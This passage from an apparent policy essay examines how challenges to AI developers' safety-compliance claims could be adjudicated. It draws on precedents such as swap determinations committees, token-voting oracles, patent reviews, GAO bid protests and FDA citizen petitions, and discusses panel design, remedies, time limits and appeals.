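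The reviewers' proposal for an independent panel would probably do more. A simple majority of a committee could send the panel any difficult question before voting. Most of the regulators they spoke to wanted to give it almost all questions about credit events, but the reviewers preferred to start with a smaller role and expand it if the panel worked well.

The reviewers also wanted committees to give reasons for every important decision. Reasons are useful because they show critics how to challenge a decision, though one member objected to giving critics this "road map". Some members had been reading arguments from one side that the other side never saw, so the reviewers recommended publishing all such papers and giving others a short time to answer them.

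Reform has been gradual. In 2020 the determinations committees still voted on their own rules. Market participants supported most of the proposals ISDA consulted on, according to Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024). In July 2025 the industry created a Governance Committee, which now oversees the five committees and can change their rules.

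That separates the people who write the rules from those who apply them, but both groups still come largely from the market. According to the website of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, the new body consists of senior market representatives, some of them from trading. The seven items on the CDS Governance Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for December included automatic acceptance of some questions and a rule on committees' published statements, but none concerned independent members.

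### Letting token holders vote

UMA's oracle settles prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Like an optimistic rollup, it accepts a proposed answer to a question, such as whether two countries signed an agreement by a certain date, unless someone disputes it during a short challenge window. Both the proposer and the challenger put up deposits. If there is a dispute, holders of UMA's digital tokens can settle it by voting, and those with more tokens get more votes.

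The argument for this design is that token holders want people to trust the oracle, because bad rulings would make their tokens less valuable. But a large bet can outweigh that interest. Suppose a voter owns $10 million in tokens and would win $2 million from a false ruling. If the ruling reduced the value of the tokens by 5%, the voter would lose $500,000 on them but still gain $1.5 million overall.

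In 2025, critics accused large token holders of deciding their own bets in this way. The accusations don't establish how those holders had bet or why they voted as they did. Such suspicions are hard to settle in a token vote because the same person can hold tokens and place bets under different names. The swap committees at least publish which firm cast each vote.

Voting by people with money at stake works better when a question has one exact answer. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system for checking whether an operator ran an AI model as it claimed. If someone disputes an output, a committee of verifiers reruns the request. The output stands if at least two thirds of them get an identical result, and otherwise the operator loses its deposit.

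As in a rollup, this is fair only if repeating the calculation always gives exactly the same result. In the company's own tests, 10,000 runs on one type of chip matched exactly, but runs on two different types never did. The design also assumes that honest verifiers control at least two thirds of the money at stake. If slightly more than a third of a committee lied, they could make an honest operator lose its deposit.

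Such a voting system could settle how an openly available model answered a particular prompt. It would be a poor way to decide whether a safeguard was "appropriate", because honest voters could disagree and rerunning the test would not show who was right. AI developers, their investors and their rivals would also have a strong incentive to buy votes. Most compliance claims therefore need an adjudicator whose identity and interests are public.

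### Four candidates for AI

| Candidate | Competence | Stake in the result | Reasons | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can hire experts, but may not have them | May have to defend its own earlier oversight | Depends on the law | Strong |
| Elected attorney general | Strong on law, needs technical advice | Votes, publicity and its own lawsuits | Few before it sues | Can investigate and sue, but a court rules |
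| Industry-funded panel | Probably high | Relies on the companies it judges for money | Depends on its own rules | Covers only companies that have agreed to it |
| Standing independent body | Depends on who sits on it | Low, if its funding is secure | Its founding rules can require them | None, unless a law or contract provides it |

A **regulator** is the obvious choice because it can fine a developer or order changes. But the Securities and Exchange Commission had strong powers when it mishandled the complaints about Bernard Madoff. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper also points out that governments depend on AI companies for their own operations and sometimes for investment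 and taxes.

A regulator that rules on a challenge may also be judging its own work. If it accepted a developer's framework without comment, it could look careless if it later ruled that the developer broke that framework. The people who rule on challenges should therefore be separate from those who supervise the developer day to day.

An **elected attorney general** would be a poor judge of challenges, because an attorney general's job is to bring cases for a court to decide. An elected official may also gain votes by attacking an unpopular company, or by leaving a major local employer alone. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI could reasonably object if he also ruled on its compliance claims.

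An **industry-funded panel** could start without a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that US bank supervision partly began this way. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its member banks and could suspend or expel any that failed the examination. The National Advertising Division is a current example of such a panel.

An industry panel should not consist of the developers, though. Supporters of the swap committees told ISDA's reviewers that members hesitate to distort a ruling because it may set a precedent that costs them money later. A bank that gains from a narrow reading of "restructuring" this year may lose from it next year. AI developers don't have such balanced interests. They might challenge one another, but they would all benefit from a lenient reading of "appropriate", because most of them use such words in their promises.

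### The proposed independent body

*Who Can Say No?* includes a term sheet for a standing independent body that would judge AI companies' public answers to questions such as who can stop a dangerous project. The body would check whether each answer contains a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has. This task is narrower than ruling on compliance claims, but an adjudicator could use much of the same design.

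The body would have five to seven members, drawn from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No AI company or investment fund that the body judges could have a seat. Each member would serve for three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove them.

A levy on AI companies and large investors would fund the body, with the money going into a common fund that someone else administers. No contributor could provide more than 20%, and the body would need two years of funding in place before its first judgment. It would publish its reasons and an annual account of its funding, decisions and mistakes. A company would see a judgment before publication, and the body would publish the company's response unchanged beside the judgment.

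These rules would prevent one angry company from firing a member or cutting off most of the money. They leave several gaps:

- **Appointment.** The term sheet describes the seats but doesn't specify who fills them. The members choose their own chair, but someone has to choose the members.
- **Collective pressure.** With a 20% cap, five AI companies could still supply all the money. The cap protects the body from any one of them, but not from all five acting together.
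- **Time.** The initial funding lasts two years and a member's term lasts three, so members could face a funding dispute while judging the companies that pay them.
- **Boycott.** The body would dissolve if no company or fund took part within two years. That avoids keeping a useless institution alive, but it also lets the companies close it by staying away.

A compulsory levy on developers would solve most of the problem of funding a challenge procedure, since a developer couldn't stop paying after it lost a case. An appointments committee without members from AI companies could fill the seats from public applications, and it should publish each appointee's financial interests.

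The body would still lack authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose judges comment publicly on proposed laws but can't stop them. They accept that a contract binds only those who sign it and that a company might withdraw or move the disputed work abroad, so they expect lasting oversight to need a law. It would probably be best for an independent body to decide whether a claim holds up and a regulator to enforce its rulings. The law could require the regulator to act on each ruling or explain publicly why it won't.

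This combination is untested, and the term sheet is explicitly a basis for discussion. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may be optimistic about how much such reviews can achieve.

### Reports of AI flaws

People who find faults in AI systems also lack a referee. Software has an established practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher tells the company about a security hole and gives it time to fix the hole before publishing. At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said he had no such standard procedure for AI. It often wasn't clear whom to tell, because a flaw in one company's model can affect every product built on it.

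Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a proposal called coordinated flaw disclosure, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). The proposal includes an adjudication process, automated checks, longer model cards, and a scope that changes as people find new uses for a model.

Adjudication is useful because people often disagree about whether an AI system's answer is a flaw. If a chatbot for programmers gives bad medical advice, its developer might reply that nobody should use it for medicine. The adjudicator would have to decide whether giving medical advice was within the model's scope, and a detailed model card would make this easier.

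However, a flaw and a false compliance claim are different findings, because a model can have a serious flaw that its developer never promised to prevent. The same body could handle both if it ruled on them separately. An upheld flaw report could then be evidence in a later challenge to a behaviour claim.

### Experts who come from the industry

Anyone who knows enough to judge an AI developer probably has worked for one, takes research money from one or hopes to work for one. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this applies to the supervisors they propose, and say rules can reduce the dependence and make it more visible but can't remove it.

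The problem is less serious for disputes about documents. ISDA's reviewers defended lawyers against a complaint that they had taken over the swap committees. The committees mostly establish facts, interpret a text and apply the text to the facts, which is what lawyers do. A retired judge who knew little about how a model works could likewise decide whether its system card reports every test a framework requires.

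Some people the reviewers consulted feared that specialists would "bamboozle" an independent member or defer to that member too much. The reviewers suggested giving independent panels a public briefing with the arguments on each side. In a challenge, the challenger and the developer would supply those arguments.

Other disputes require technical knowledge. A judge can't easily tell whether a test of short programming tasks is good evidence of a model's ability to work alone for days. The panel could appoint a technical adviser, who has no vote, to answer such questions. The panel would put its questions in writing and publish the answers, and both sides could respond before the ruling. An adviser could still mislead the panel, but only in public answers that the challenger and the developer, who have opposite interests, could dispute.

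The panel's members and advisers should also declare any shares, research funding and job negotiations. People who hold shares in the developer or a close rival shouldn't take part. People who have campaigned for a particular ruling shouldn't either, since a critic can be as committed to a result as an employee. Each side should be able to object to a member on these grounds, but not to choose a replacement.

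Rosenbacke and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period between working for a supervisor and working for an AI company. But the field changes quickly, so an expert who left a developer two years ago may never have worked with its current methods. The adjudicator could reasonably apply a long period to voting members, who mainly need judgment, and a shorter one to advisers, who need up-to-date knowledge.

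A panel with a legally trained majority could decide whether OpenAI's framework made misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex conditional on long-range autonomy. It would need a technical adviser to judge whether the proxy tests were good evidence that the model lacked that autonomy. Neither the panel members nor the adviser should have a financial interest in OpenAI or a competitor. The panel should publish its reasons on both questions.

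## Remedies, time limits and appeals

A panel that rules against a developer must also decide what the developer has to do. The remedy should depend on how sure the panel is and whether a wrong choice could be corrected later.

### What a ruling can order

The table lists five possible orders, from mildest to strongest.

| Order | When it fits | If the ruling was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected statement | The developer hasn't supported its claim | The developer restores the old text |
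| Published finding | The claim is unsupported or false, and the finding specifies which | The adjudicator publishes the reversal, which fewer people may read |
| Inspection | Public evidence can't settle the claim, and a lot depends on it | The developer has opened its files for nothing |
| Fine | The evidence contradicts the claim | The state repays the money with interest |
| Halt to release | The release could do severe, irreversible harm (the worse the harm, the less proof it takes) | Nobody can give the developer its lost weeks back |

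An inspection requires privileged access and is harsher than a published finding, but it needs less proof because its purpose is to find out what happened.

A halt is the hardest order to get right because both possible mistakes are expensive. Let p be the chance that the claim is false, L the average irreversible harm from releasing the model if it is false, and C the cost of the delay if it is true. A halt is worthwhile when:

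> p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a halt would cost an honest developer $20 million. If releasing the model on a false claim would do $180 million of lasting harm on average, a 10% chance that the claim is false is enough to justify a halt. If the harm would average only $5 million, the panel should be at least 80% sure that the claim is false before ordering one. These figures are invented, and real estimates of the harm would be very rough, partly because a model that was never given a safety test might well have passed it.

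The developer should be able to end a halt by doing what it promised. If it skipped a one-week test, it can run the test, publish the result and release the model if the result allows. The halt would then delay release by about a week, which makes the halt much easier to justify.

Orders can also become stricter after repeated failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for a different kind of check, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understand it. The paper proposes these audits because AI now writes most of the code at leading developers. A team with a minor gap in understanding would get a deadline to fix it. A team that fails would have to pause the release of anything that depends on its work. After repeated failures, the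 unit would lose its permission to release models, and the company would have to roll back releases it has already made.

### How appeals correct mistakes

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains why a legal system might have appeals instead of spending the money on making first rulings more accurate. Losing parties often know something about whether the ruling was wrong. If most of those who appeal were wronged, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing only a few cases. This is also a reason to let losing parties, rather than the higher court, choose which cases to reopen.

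Something has to discourage the parties who lost fairly, and a filing cost can do this. Suppose an appeal reverses a wrong ruling with probability q1 and a right one with a smaller probability q2. A reversal is worth S to the losing party, and appealing costs c, which includes lawyers as well as any fee. Only the wronged parties gain by appealing if:

> q2 × S < c < q1 × S

Suppose $1 million is at stake, and an appeal succeeds with probability q1 = 0.6 if the party lost wrongly and q2 = 0.1 if it lost fairly. For only wrongly losing parties to gain by appealing, an appeal has to cost between $100,000 and $600,000. At $250,000, a party that lost wrongly gains $350,000 on average by appealing, while a party that lost fairly would be $150,000 worse off. If lawyers alone cost $250,000, the appeal body doesn't need to charge a fee.

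A deposit would work over a wider range of amounts. In this example, ignoring other costs, any deposit between about $111,000 and $1.5 million deters only the bad appeals. Parties that lost fairly would forfeit it nine times in ten, and wronged parties only four times in ten.

All this assumes that everyone has the same stake. If the stakes differ, no single filing cost works:

| Losing party | Value of a reversal | Cost that deters only bad appeals |
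|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | $50,000 | $5,000 to $30,000 |
| Party in the example | $1 million | $100,000 to $600,000 |
| Developer facing a long halt | $50 million | $5 million to $30 million |

A uniform appeal fee of $250,000 would prevent the nonprofit from ever appealing without ever stopping the developer. A nonprofit might value a win at $1 million and still be unable to find $250,000 in cash, so appeal fees, like challengers' deposits, should vary with a party's means as well as its stake.

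A filing cost also fails to sort appeals if the losing party can't tell whether the ruling was wrong. Suppose one ruling in five is wrong. A party that knows only this expects to win an appeal with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%. Every losing party in the example then expects to gain $200,000, so all of them appeal if filing costs less than that and none do if it costs more. Challengers will often be in this position, because an outsider doesn't know whether a safety committee met. The developer does know, so a filing cost should sort its appeals better than the challenger's.

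Schwartz (2009), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, finds two major flaws in the model, one of which is that it treats litigants differently before trial courts and appeals courts. The model also depends on appeal judges inferring nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. If only wronged parties appealed, judges who noticed this could reverse every appealed ruling without reading it, and parties who had lost fairly would then start appealing too.

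Appeals may also improve rulings that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal leads adjudicators to make better decisions, and that this costs little if they can foresee which decisions a party would appeal. But a panel could also take less care because it expects someone else to catch its mistakes.

Where a filing cost does a poor job of separating strong appeals from weak ones, the appeal body can do some of the screening itself. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, recommends no appeal when the initial chance of success is below a threshold, a preliminary review in the middle range, and a direct appeal above that. A challenge procedure could allow a direct appeal whenever the panel was split, much as the swap committees send questions they can't agree on to outside reviewers. In other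 cases, the losing side would need the appeal body's permission, which it could grant or refuse after reading a few pages.

### Patent review: who gets a hearing

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. In inter partes review, anyone except the owner can ask the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to cancel a patent because the invention wasn't new or was obvious. The challenger may rely only on earlier patents and printed publications, which anyone can read.

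A challenger must wait nine months after the USPTO grants the patent before filing. A company sued for infringement must file within a year of receiving the lawsuit. The patent owner has three months to respond, and the USPTO then has three months to decide whether to start a review. A panel of the office's judges must normally finish the review within another year, or eighteen months for good cause. A ruling therefore usually comes about a year and a half after filing, before any appeal.

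To get a review, the challenger must show a "reasonable likelihood" of defeating at least one of the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers. Baker Botts' *Estoppel Considerations In Post-Grant Proceedings* (2026) explains that meeting this standard does not guarantee a review, because the head of the USPTO can still refuse. In March 2025 the acting head, Coke Morgan Stewart, created a separate first stage for such refusals. Her successor, John Squires, also took over the decision on the merits in October 2025. He also considers how old the patent is, how long the challenger waited, and whether the accused products are made in the United States.

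The effect on challengers was large. According to Legal 500's *IPR By The Numbers* (2026), which also counts a smaller, related type of petition, the office granted a review in 68% of its decisions in fiscal year 2024, 50% in 2025 and 41% in 2026. In the year to September 2026, 438 of 782 petitions failed at the first stage, before the office considered their merits. Of the 493 decisions at the later stage, 379 (77%) favoured the challenger. Challengers responded by filing only 500 petitions that year, down from 1,433.

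Many challengers turned to reexamination, an older procedure in which the requester generally has to rely on the first filing. Requests reached a record of more than 330 in the second quarter of 2026. If a challenge procedure for AI discouraged challengers, they would probably go back to publishing their complaints and hoping for a response.

Squires has since reversed part of the change. Quinn (2026), in *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*, reports that panels of judges will again decide the merits from 16 November 2026. Squires still decides whether to refuse a petition on other grounds, and can do so without a full explanation. National Law Review's *PTAB Panels Regain Merits-Based Institution as Reexamination Filings Rise* adds that the panels must explain their decisions in writing, and that different judges will conduct the review itself. Using different judges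 addresses Squires's 2025 concern that judges who choose their own cases may seem to be choosing their own workload.

Under one of the new guidelines, the panel is to treat the challenger as not having met the threshold if both sides' arguments are reasonably supported. This would be a bad rule to copy for compliance claims, where the arguments may be evenly balanced only because the developer holds the missing record. In a patent case, both sides can read the earlier publications.

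The USPTO's refusals are also hard to appeal because a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, left them largely beyond judicial review, according to Legal 500. If an AI challenge procedure had the same weakness, a new agency head could nearly close it without changing the burden of proof. The law should therefore list the permitted grounds for refusing a challenge, require written reasons, and let the challenger ask someone outside the agency to review a refusal.

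Patent challengers who reach a final decision usually defeat at least some of the claims at issue. USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026) covers 244 final decisions between October 2025 and March 2026. Challengers defeated all the claims at issue in 149 of them, some in 46 and none in 49. Either side can then appeal to the Federal Circuit, which had decided 1,531 appeals from these and similar reviews by the end of November 2025, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics for September-November 2025*. In November, the court upheld the office on every issue in six cases and reversed or vacated its decision in two, though such figures alone are weak evidence of how often the office is right.

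### Arguing the same point twice

After a final decision in a patent review, the challenger can't contest the same patent claim again using arguments that it raised, or reasonably could have raised, in the review. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), an advocacy document written on behalf of patent owners, criticizes this bar for applying only to the challenger and those closely connected with it, which leaves others free to bring a new challenge. C4IP cites a USPTO study in which 54% of petitions were one of several filed against the same patent.

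The problem would be worse in a challenge procedure with open standing, because there would be no limit on the number of later challengers. A ruling on a compliance claim should therefore bind everyone, unless someone finds public evidence that the panel hasn't seen. This would protect an honest developer from having to win the same argument repeatedly.

If a failed challenge bars later ones, a developer could encourage a friendly challenger to file a deliberately weak case and lose, protecting a false claim from challenges by anyone else. To prevent this, the adjudicator should publish each challenge as soon as it arrives and give others ten business days to add evidence.

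A developer might also pay a challenger to drop the case. Settlements are common in patent reviews, and USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026) counts 151 in the nine months to June, or 14% of the proceedings that ended. Settling usually makes sense in patent cases, where the parties mostly have their own money at stake. But the public would keep relying on a false compliance claim after a settlement, so the panel should be able to finish the case without the challenger.

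### Procurement protests: a ruling in 100 days

Disputes over US government contract awards follow a much faster procedure. A company that loses a bid can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, arguing that the awarding agency broke the procurement rules or its own stated criteria.

Some protests closely resemble a challenge to a consistency claim. In a June 2026 case, an agency's request for offers allowed it to consider records of past performance more than three years old, but it ignored one bidder's older record. GAO compared the request with the agency's evaluation and found the evaluation unreasonable. However, a protester's lawyers can usually see the agency's internal records under a confidentiality order, while someone challenging an AI developer couldn't see the developer's.

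The protester normally has ten days to file from when it knew or should have known the basis for its protest. The agency must respond within 30 days. If GAO notifies the agency soon enough after the award, usually within ten days, the agency must suspend the contract until GAO decides. The agency's leadership can override this automatic stay for urgent reasons.

By law, GAO must report to Congress every decision that takes more than 100 days and every recommendation that an agency doesn't fully carry out. It reported no cases of either in fiscal year 2026, even though it can only recommend remedies. It had also met the 100-day limit in every case the year before (GAO, 2025). The reporting requirement probably encourages GAO to decide on time and agencies to follow its recommendations.

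However, a government shutdown closed GAO's protest work for 43 days in late 2025, with 249 cases in progress, and GAO extended the deadlines by up to 43 days. If an adjudicator of AI compliance claims lost its funding for six weeks, some of its rulings would come too late to matter.

| GAO protests | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 1,658 | 2,025 | 1,803 | 1,688 | 1,587 |
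| Decided on the merits | 455 | 608 | 386 | 380 | 412 |
| Upheld | 59 | 188 | 61 | 53 | 43 |
| Share of merits decisions upheld | 13% | 31% | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| Share of protesters who got some relief | 51% | 57% | 52% | 52% | 50% |

These figures come from National Law Review's *GAO’s FY 2026 Bid Protest Report*. Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026) reports that 10% is the lowest share GAO has upheld in any annual report going back to fiscal year 2001. But about half of protesters still got some relief, mostly because agencies took corrective action before GAO ruled. Agencies don't have to explain why they do this. Some may be fixing real errors and others avoiding a delay.

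AI developers should have the same chance to correct a claim early, but the adjudicator should publish both the original claim and the correction, so that a pattern of false claims stays visible.

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress included a "loser pays" provision that penalises some unsuccessful protesters. In Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), three lawyers from Covington & Burling argue that GAO's figures show no wave of frivolous protests. Much like a deposit, a penalty for losing deters a small bidder more than a large one with an equally good case.

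### When a ruling comes too late

Leading AI developers often release new models only weeks or a few months apart. A developer that released one every eight weeks would release nine more during a patent review that took eighteen months, and one more during a GAO protest that took the full 100 days.

A challenge procedure could be faster than either. The sequence for shifting the burden of proof gives the developer 15 business days to answer and the challenger ten to reply. With one week to screen the challenge and two to write the ruling, the whole case takes eight weeks. That would still be too slow for some orders:

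- **Corrections, published findings and fines** remain useful after a model has been replaced, because they affect what the developer writes about the next one.
- **Inspections** work only while the records exist, so the developer should have to preserve them from the day someone files.
- **Halts** lose value every day after release. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not the harm it has already done. If the developer has let people download the model, they can keep using their copies whatever the panel orders.

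A halt can also come too late when a model has never been released, because outsiders may not know it exists until the risky period is over. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models that developers were using only internally.

A halt therefore needs a faster procedure that starts before release. If developers had to publish the system card three weeks before release, challengers could have five business days to file, the developer five to answer and the panel five to rule. This would also delay releases by developers whose claims are accurate, so it makes sense only for models that reach one of the framework's danger levels.

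Challengers who want a correction or a fine should get much longer than ten days, which is enough for a bidder that already knows the contract but hardly enough for a nonprofit reading a 100-page system card. Evidence can also emerge months later. Five years would be a reasonable maximum, because California requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their documents for that long.

All these limits should be public in advance, as Abiri recommends for any second look at a decision. Without a deadline, a developer that expects to replace a model in two months can wait for the challenge to become irrelevant.

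Copying GAO's automatic stay would be riskier. If filing a challenge stopped a release for 100 days, a rival could profit from a case it had no chance of winning. The panel should instead decide during screening whether to pause the release, using the formula for halts. It should end any pause as soon as the developer produces the missing record.

### Obligations during an appeal

A deadline for the first ruling achieves little if the developer can suspend the ruling by appealing. Suppose a halt costs a developer $2 million a week and an appeal takes six weeks. If the appeal suspends the halt, the developer saves $12 million by appealing, even if it is certain to lose. The filing costs in the $1 million example would not deter it.

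Under the proposal for comprehension audits, if a team appeals against a failed audit, every restriction stays in force until the team fixes the problem or a review board changes the finding. If the audit meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold under the same restrictions until the meeting is held, so a team can't avoid them by stalling.

The review board can order a new audit, but Bodkin and colleagues strongly encourage it to rely on the record of the original meeting, so that the team can't use the extra time to learn what it should have known before. An appeal over a compliance claim should also rely only on the evidence the first panel saw and any public documents that neither side could have found earlier.

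Nobody has tried the rule, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest wouldn't test it because it wouldn't include binding restrictions. Under the rule, a developer that was right all along would still lose $12 million in the example while it waited. Appeals against halts should therefore be heard first and take no more than ten business days, which would reduce the loss to $4 million.

Some orders should be suspended during an appeal because they can't be reversed. An inspector can't forget what the files contained, so an inspection should wait while the developer preserves the records. The developer can pay a fine into an account that neither side can use until the appeal is decided. A corrected statement should appear at once, with a note that the developer has appealed. The promise in the developer's framework should stay binding throughout, because appealing a ruling isn't a reason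 to stop safety tests.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, these rules would support a correction, a published finding that OpenAI's claim was unsupported, and perhaps an inspection of its evidence on autonomy, but not a fine or a halt. If the Midas Project had filed a formal challenge on 10 February, five days after the release, the eight-week timetable would have produced a ruling in early April. The ruling would have come too late to affect any internal use before the release, but in time to settle which safeguards OpenAI's next model with High cyber ability needed.

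## How reliable challenge procedures have been

A quick ruling helps nobody if it is likely to be wrong. Many procedures publish how often challengers win, but that number says little about whether the rulings are right. Reliability is better treated as five separate measures:

1. **Coverage** is the share of all breaches that anyone ever challenges.
2. **Wrongful dismissals** are the share of valid challenges that the adjudicator rejects.
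3. **Wrongful findings** are the share of invalid challenges that the adjudicator upholds.
4. **Speed** is the time from filing to ruling.
5. **Resistance to abuse** is how hard it is to profit from the procedure without being right.

A challenge procedure can do well on some measures and badly on others. For example, the SEC could have answered every complaint about Bernard Madoff within a week and still wrongly dismissed them all.

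### Why success rates don't measure accuracy

Suppose an adjudicator upholds 80% of valid challenges and 5% of invalid ones. The table shows the outcomes of 100 challenges when 10 are valid and when 40 are valid.

| | 10 valid | 40 valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid challenges upheld | 8 | 32 |
| Invalid challenges upheld | 4.5 | 3 |
| Share of all challenges upheld | 12.5% | 35% |
| Share of upheld rulings that are right | 64% | 91% |
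| Share of dismissals that are right | 98% | 88% |

The adjudicator is equally accurate in both columns, so the challengers' success rate nearly triples only because they filed better cases. In the first column, more than a third of the findings against developers are wrong, so a developer that loses there has fair grounds for complaint.

If most challenges are weak, the adjudicator should work hardest to avoid upholding invalid ones. If 10 of 100 challenges are valid, upholding all 10 would raise the share of upheld challenges that are valid only from 64% to 69%. Reducing the percentage of invalid challenges that are upheld from 5% to 1% would raise that share from 64% to 90%.

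Settlements distort the figures too. If developers in the second column correct their claims in 30 of the 40 valid cases before any ruling, the adjudicator decides 10 valid cases and 60 invalid ones, and upholds about 11 challenges. The success rate drops from 35% to 16%, even though more of the valid challenges have had some effect. Early corrections by agencies may similarly lower the success rate of procurement protests.

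A second panel could measure the accuracy of rulings by deciding a random sample of cases again without seeing the first ruling, though both panels might make the same mistakes. Estimating coverage, the share of false claims that challengers find, requires checking claims nobody challenged. For example, outsiders might challenge 40 of 1,000 claims and find that 12 are false. If a check of 100 randomly chosen unchallenged claims then finds five false ones, about 48 of the 960 unchallenged claims are probably false, and challengers found only 12 of about 60 false claims, or 20%.

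None of the three precedents below has undergone checks like these, so the selection problem may have skewed their records.

### Drug petitions: losing can still pay

Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take or refrain from some action. The relevant ones ask it to act on a pending application for a generic drug, a cheaper copy of a brand-name medicine. Lawyers call them 505(q) petitions, after the section of the law that covers them. The petitioner typically argues that the copy needs more testing or doesn't deliver the active ingredient in the same way as the original.

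In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti examined all 124 such petitions filed between 2011 and 2015, using a law blog's public tracker. Brand-name manufacturers filed 92% of them. Of the FDA's 109 substantive decisions, the study counts 100 (92%) as denials and 9 as grants.

That rate depends on a judgment about 23 mixed decisions, in which the FDA granted part of a petition and denied the rest. Carrier and Minniti read each one and classed 17 as essentially denied and 6 as essentially granted. When the FDA refused to require more tests of a generic eye drug but agreed to disclose its testing methods, for example, they counted a denial, which seems reasonable. Without the reclassification, the figures would be 76% denied, 3% granted and 21% mixed, close to the FDA's own count. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 265 petitions resolved from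 2008 to September 2023. The FDA denied 71% of them, granted 4% and gave mixed decisions on 22%. Petitioners withdrew the rest.

The timing of the petitions is more suspicious than their high denial rate, which doesn't prove abuse because sincere petitioners can be wrong and the FDA can be wrong to deny them. For 50 of the 129 brand-name products involved, a manufacturer filed a petition within six months of the end of a patent or another period of legal protection, and the FDA denied 49 of those 50 petitions. Bayer filed one the day before the only patent on its contraceptive device Mirena expired. Teva filed eight over its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, and the FDA denied them all, the last on the day it approved a generic. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017), a separate study, also found that manufacturers filed late, as a last attempt to hold off competition.

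Some late filing is innocent, because generic applications tend to come up for approval around the time protection ends. Carrier and Minniti's evidence on petition length is even weaker. They argue that manufacturers file long petitions to slow the FDA down, and point out that it granted only one of the 31 longer-than-average petitions it decided (3%). But it granted only eight of the other 78 (10%), and with nine grants in total, the difference could easily be chance.

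The manufacturer's incentive to file is hard to dispute, however, because delaying competition by a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a petition costs $300,000 to prepare and each day without competition is worth $1 million. Filing then breaks even with a 1% chance of a 30-day delay, even if the petition has no chance of success on its merits. Unlike in the filing formula used earlier for challengers, the reward doesn't depend on winning, because the manufacturer gains from any delay while the FDA reviews the petition.

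It is unclear how much delay petitions have caused. The FDA has reported only a handful of delayed approvals, but Carrier's later article *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* explains that the agency doesn't count a delay if it answers the petition within the legal deadline. A petition could therefore hold up a generic for months without appearing in the statistics. The FDA also approved six generics on the same day it denied petitions against them. Outsiders can't tell whether it held back the approvals until it had dealt with the petitions, or held back the denials so that manufacturers couldn't sue over them before the generics reached the market.

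### What the reforms did

Congress tried to fix the problem in 2007 by barring the FDA from delaying approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless public health required it. Congress also gave the agency 180 days to decide on a petition, which it later cut to 150, and let the agency dismiss a petition summarily if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face.

The FDA may deny a citizen petition outright if its primary purpose is to delay a drug's approval and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. By 2018 the agency had never used that power. It can't tell a company's purpose from a document about drug safety, and almost any petition written by competent scientists looks plausible at first glance. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* recommends dropping both conditions and considering the petition's timing instead.

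The FDA has mostly met the deadline, but partly by moving staff from other work, including other citizen petitions. The law makes the agency put a manufacturer's objection to a rival ahead of petitions that may raise more important safety concerns.

In September 2019 the FDA issued guidance on how it would identify petitions meant to delay approvals. If it found one, it might say so in its response, would report the finding to Congress, and intended to refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The FDA resolved an average of 21 petitions a year from fiscal year 2008 to 2018 and about 7 a year from 2019 to 2023. In 2023 it received four petitions and reported no delayed approvals.

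The FDA suggests that the guidance may have contributed to the fall. It can't be the whole explanation, because resolutions had already dropped from 21 to 8 in fiscal year 2019, which ended the month the guidance came out. Manufacturers may have reacted to the draft they had seen in October 2018. The guidance also set out which petitions the FDA counts as 505(q) petitions, so part of the fall could come from a change in counting.

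In 2017 the FTC tried to punish one manufacturer directly by suing Shire ViroPharma. It alleged that the company had made 46 filings about a single drug, 24 of them petition filings, and had cost consumers hundreds of millions of dollars. The courts dismissed the case because the alleged conduct had ended years before the FTC sued, so they never decided whether the filings were abusive.

According to Akin's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026), committees in both chambers of Congress had by late July approved bills that would give the FDA more freedom to dismiss petitions meant to delay. Another pending bill, the *Stop STALLING Act*, would let the FTC act against sham petitions.

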